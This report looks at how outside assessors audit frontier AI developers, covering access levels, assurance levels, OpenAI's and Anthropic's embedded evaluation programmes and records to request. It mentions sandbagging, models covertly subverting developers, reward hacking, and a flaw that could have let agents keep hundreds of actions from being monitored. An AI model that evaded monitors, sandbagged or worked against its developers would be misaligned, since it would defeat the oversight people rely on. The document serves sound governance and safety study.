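An assessor who enters a company by agreement can work without waiting for a lawsuit or a leak, but must accept the company's terms. Those terms largely determine which of the company's claims the assessor can check and which the assessor must take on trust.

### What each kind of access can support

An assessor who has only public documents can check whether a company's statements agree with one another and when they changed, but usually not whether they are true.

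Assessors with access to a model can test it directly, and OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. A successful attack proves that the tested version has a weakness, but a failed one may only reflect weak elicitation or sandbagging. For its evaluation of GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The answers were useful, but they were still OpenAI's own account.

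In early 2026 METR went further and assessed whole companies. Each developer that took part in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically rather than tied to releases, so it can cover models that are never released to the public.

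Confidential documents let an assessor judge the argument behind a company's conclusion. When Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, METR (2025) received the unredacted text and a draft internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. The internal review was probably the most useful of these, since it showed what informed colleagues thought of the argument. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions, which requires seeing what was removed.

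Reviewers with this access sometimes disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The report also relied on internal test suites and monitoring that Anthropic had only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that METR had seen some of this evidence in other projects but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

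Interviews are better for finding leads than for confirming facts. For example, an assessor who hears that a team asked for more time should look for a record of the request.

The deepest access lets assessors search a company's systems for themselves. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the software OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One flaw they found could have let agents prevent hundreds of actions from being monitored. A document describing the monitor would be unlikely to reveal a flaw its designers had missed. Assessors also need this sort of access to support a claim that a set of records is complete, because otherwise the company chooses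 what they see.

### The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Readers of an assessment need to know how much the assessor had to take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend AAL-1, which they equate with the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach soon, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller look at risks across the company.

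AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had materially deceived them. That standard is extremely demanding, and the proposal sensibly treats it as a research goal. In practice, a company could advertise "AAL-2" for an audit of one product, and customers could mistakenly take the label to cover everything the company does.

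The proposed scope should make that harder. It includes deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the company as well as its models, with access to staff, governance records and information on how computing power is allocated. A single audit could be narrower, as long as other audits covered the rest.

Auditors would also state the conditions on which each finding depends, and the finding would lapse when a condition changed. The test of OpenAI's monitoring shows why findings should expire. METR and Redwood assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. By the time their summary appeared on 22 October, OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. The summary, though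 good evidence about the system in July, was therefore weak evidence about it in October. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic deep audits, reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated checks of whatever changes fastest.

Each published report would give the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public might receive a redacted version, while the board, the executives and in some cases regulators would read the full report. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The proposal also calls for a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

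### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced its first agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September.

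| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Free choice of priorities within that run; a second project on monitoring not yet agreed |
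| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; no publication of results about internal-only models |

OpenAI and the assessor agree on a scope at the start of each engagement. Apollo's is the most ambitious because it examines one concern, subversion, throughout development. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. A clean result in one area could hide a problem in another, so it helps that the same team covers all four.

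METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work covers less. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The largest run is still a good place to look, and METR can change its searches and experiments as it learns.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run an eight-week follow-up in early 2027 on how test results feed into release decisions. Of the announced projects, the follow-up comes closest to the governance questions that assessors could answer from internal records.

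#### Working on site and talking to staff

The protocols provide for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. This may involve controls like those in the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, when OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. Such controls protect OpenAI's code, but an escort can also discourage employees from stopping to talk to the researchers.

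The arrangement is most restrictive about conversations. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can ask to speak to more. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work.

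Even after a permitted conversation, Apollo can't publish what it learned unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Attestation guards against an engineer's faulty memory and makes the company answerable for the fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say in whether Apollo can publish information that the official papers leave out. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cancelled a test to save a week. If OpenAI declines to attest and no document mentions the cancellation, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

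This is more worrying because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated grounds were inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. The company may have had good cause, but the firings are likely to make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

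#### Disputes, conflicts and publication

OpenAI's protocols cover oversight and dispute resolution, but the remedy readers can count on is public disclosure. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. This improves on the summer test, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted something.

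Publicity works slowly, however, and a two-month argument over a dataset would take up half of a four-month project. An assessor should therefore ask who settles disputes and by when. Whoever settles them should not manage the team under review. The Safety and Security Committee would be a reasonable choice, since it doesn't depend on the release going ahead and would learn about the problem by hearing the dispute.

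The protocols also call for assessors to disclose conflicts and observe cooling-off periods, which limit moves between assessor and company. Goodfire's independence is hard to judge. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A refusal is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of another offer still gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it resembles technical consulting more than an audit.

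The last set of rules concerns publication and responsible disclosure periods, which usually give a company time to repair a flaw before anyone describes it publicly. That delay makes sense for an unpatched hole in the monitoring, but repair time would be a poor reason to delay a finding that executives had ignored a warning.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can publish findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices without its approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted text.

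Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's approved list. It may matter more than any difference in computer access, because employees can volunteer information that the assessors didn't know to ask for.

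The exclusions cover customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA describes these as off limits to the team, while UA.News lists them as material that Anthropic can have removed from publications. The difference matters for privileged material, which can still guide METR's work if METR can read it but not publish it. If METR can't read it, an executive who copies a lawyer into a discussion might keep METR from seeing that discussion, even though the law would not protect every such message.

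Only METR has this access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside assessors. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. A statement that Anthropic has outside evaluators can therefore refer to anything from a review of one chapter to a team with company laptops.

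No published finding is yet known to come from the embedded team. METR's list of publications (METR, 2026) includes reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. On 5 November METR also published a large study of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said work on the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

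### Scope, money and the final text

Both companies choose their assessors and can decline to renew them. METR or Apollo could keep its judgement independent and still know that it might not be invited back if its tone is harsh. Standard contract terms would help, because a developer could no longer choose the assessor that asked for the least. OpenAI says that standards for embedded assessments don't exist yet and that it will deepen its relationships with assessors over time. But standards for outside evaluation in general have begun to appear, such as AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency (METR, 2025).

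Payment is a smaller problem at METR than elsewhere. It takes no money from developers for its work and is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could manage financially if a developer stopped inviting it. But donations can't replace the access itself. An assessor that earns fees from a developer depends on that developer for both money and access.

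Neither company can simply suppress an unfavourable report by METR or Apollo, but both can remove evidence from it, and an unfavourable conclusion without evidence is easy to dismiss. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the investigation covers. That is a fair standard for an audit, but it undervalues the pilots as research, since Apollo could discover that OpenAI's training rewards subversion even if OpenAI had approved every person Apollo spoke to.

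The larger gap is in which records assessors can see. OpenAI's list of access includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with researchers and engineers, but doesn't mention board papers, launch plans or commercial contracts. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic's terms cover its "practices", but access modelled on a risk assessment team's might not include a board's briefing pack or a cloud contract. OpenAI's projects seem closest to AAL-1, with unusually deep technical access. METR's place at Anthropic could support an AAL-2 audit if the team looks at how executives and directors make decisions.

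### The case for secrecy, and how other auditors answer it

Developers have good reason to worry about security when they give outside assessors access. An assessor who spends four months inside OpenAI and then joins a rival could take valuable knowledge without copying any files. Assessors are also targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but someone trying to steal an unreleased model's secrets might well target a nonprofit assessor before a developer such as Anthropic.

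Negotiations over access are difficult because some information is both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk. METR's November study is the clearest example. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger.

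That is a good argument against publishing the evidence, but not for letting only METR and Anthropic see it. A second cleared assessor could read the full study and report whether it supports the conclusions. Readers would then have two independent judgements, and competitors would learn no more detail.

Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, prospective buyers, product-testing laboratories and security specialists hired to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues borrow several methods from such work. One is to show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarize material that is too sensitive to share directly. This needs caution for now, because AI analysts made errors in the Hugging Face investigation.

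Anthropic gives independent researchers employee-level access and compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Unlike these researchers, bank examiners act under legal authority, and the bank can't end their stay. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs adds in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of examiners, while six people with employee-level access could spend most of their time keeping up with what employees write. Random samples and a short list of priorities would help them more than additional documents.

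### What an internal audit function adds

An internal audit team could keep checking a developer's work after the outside assessors leave. In an ordinary company, this team reviews how the company manages risk and reports directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work it reviews. Gomez and colleagues explain how a frontier developer could create one.

Outside assessors can audit a developer at three levels. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, interfere most with releases and go out of date fastest as attackers find new techniques. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as monitoring and access controls, fall in the middle. Audits of governance, including who may approve a release and how warnings reach them, cost the least and stay valid longest, but are among the most neglected.

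An internal auditor could have been useful at OpenAI in June 2026. An outside tester might have found that agents could misuse a server. The auditor could have tested how the company would respond, for example by staging an alarm on a Saturday and checking whether it reached someone with the authority and information to stop the work.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. They consider more frequent audits, quick reviews after particular events and continuous checks, all of which demand more of staff. For the audit team, they favour an internal chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. Employees could handle the most sensitive material, and the specialists would add skills and some independence from the company.

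The weakness of internal audit is its limited independence. The company pays the auditors' salaries, and it takes courage to tell a board that a founder ignored the rules, especially if the founder controls most of the votes. Internal audit reports normally stay inside the company, but they would be valuable for an outside assessor to request because they are written for directors who need to know what is wrong. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance but lets them decide how to organise it.

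### Ten records to request

The table ranks first the records most likely to change an assessor's view of a release decision. This order is a judgement made for this report, and another assessor could reasonably choose a different one.

| Rank | Record | Question it answers | Least access that would do | Check against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision note for one release, with the papers attached | Who decided, when and on what evidence? | Reading it on the premises | System logs showing who received and opened the papers |
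| 2 | Original test memo with counts and transcripts | What did the testers find, and what did they doubt? | The memo and a random sample of transcripts, with dangerous details removed | Server logs of all test runs |
| 3 | Alerts that staff closed without stopping work | Which warnings did people see and accept? | A supervised search of the ticket system | The monitoring software's own alert log |
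| 4 | Internal criticism and dissent | Who objected, and did anyone answer? | Reading it on the premises, with names removed | Private interviews with staff whom the assessor picks |
| 5 | Board or committee briefing pack and minutes | What did the overseers know? | The pack for one release, without legal advice | The decision note and test memo |
| 6 | Test plan from before the tests began | What did the company decide not to find out? | A copy of the plan | Bookings of computing time and the final results |
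| 7 | Dated drafts of thresholds and interpretations | Did the standard exist before the result? | The documents' version history | Dates of the test results |
| 8 | List of private agreements | Did money or access depend on the launch? | Types of terms, without names or prices | Confidential questions to a random sample of customers |
| 9 | Register of retention exceptions and deletions | Which evidence no longer exists, and why? | The register, with customers' names replaced by codes | Account settings and deletion logs |
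| 10 | Earlier assessors' recommendations and the company's replies | Did the company repair what others found? | The list of repairs, with dates | A new test of several repairs |

Assessors should ask for the decision note first, partly because it takes the company little effort to produce and lists the other papers. If a developer has no such note for a major release, its absence is an important finding that an assessor can make early. The test memo is nearly as important, but even a perfect memo can't show that anyone with authority read it.

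Private agreements rank low because most contracts have nothing to do with safety, though a single clause could explain a particular decision better than any higher-ranked record. An assessor should request the retention register on the first day, regardless of its rank, because some of the other records may be due for deletion.

Checking one record against another, which is how the gaps in OpenAI's first set of transcripts were found, works only if the two records come from different sources. If a briefing pack and a system card both copy the same summary, they will match even if that summary is wrong.

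Assessors with the access METR has at Anthropic could probably obtain the second, third and sixth records without much help. OpenAI's four assessors could see parts of the second and third. The published terms of both programmes leave it unclear whether anyone will see the first, fifth or eighth records.

### Tracing one release: Claude Opus 5.5

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, includes a claim about how much faster the company's models were improving than before. The pace of improvement matters for governance because an AI-driven doubling of that pace can trigger a full external review under Anthropic's policy.

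Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into one index and compares how fast the index rises in different periods. The fastest recent gains came from models that outsiders couldn't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that an unreleased "Model 2" finished training in July and "Model 3" in August or September. Anthropic staff may therefore have had scores for at least one of these models when they wrote the card.

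The card gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's November study used the same index and found 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said its figure was higher than Haiku's because it had included newer unreleased models, and 1.9 is consistent with "at least 1.5". To find out whether the card was as informative as it could have been, an assessor needs the version of the index that staff had on 22 September. If that version already showed 1.9, Anthropic published a true but rather low minimum. If the later scores had not arrived, the card reflected what staff knew.

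No public record shows whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer considered the doubling test when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, or what they concluded. In November METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had read her colleagues' study and the policy, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic would report on where it stood. Outside assessors therefore cannot compare Cotra's view with any determination Anthropic has made.

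The numbers don't establish whether AI has doubled the pace. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so its contribution alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, short of a doubling. But METR puts the overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at 3 the same calculation gives 2.6. The index could also overstate the speed-up, since it measures tasks that are easy to check. Either conclusion is defensible, so the record to request is the dated determination, along with any earlier note on whether "doubling" means the total speed-up or only AI's share of it.

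In informal polls on Slack, employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This third mismatch is the largest and probably the least important. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR had already criticised Anthropic's February argument that the risk was low for relying on a staff survey. An assessor who discounts a reassuring survey should also discount an alarming one, unless its method is better. The questionnaire and the number of replies would help an assessor judge the method.
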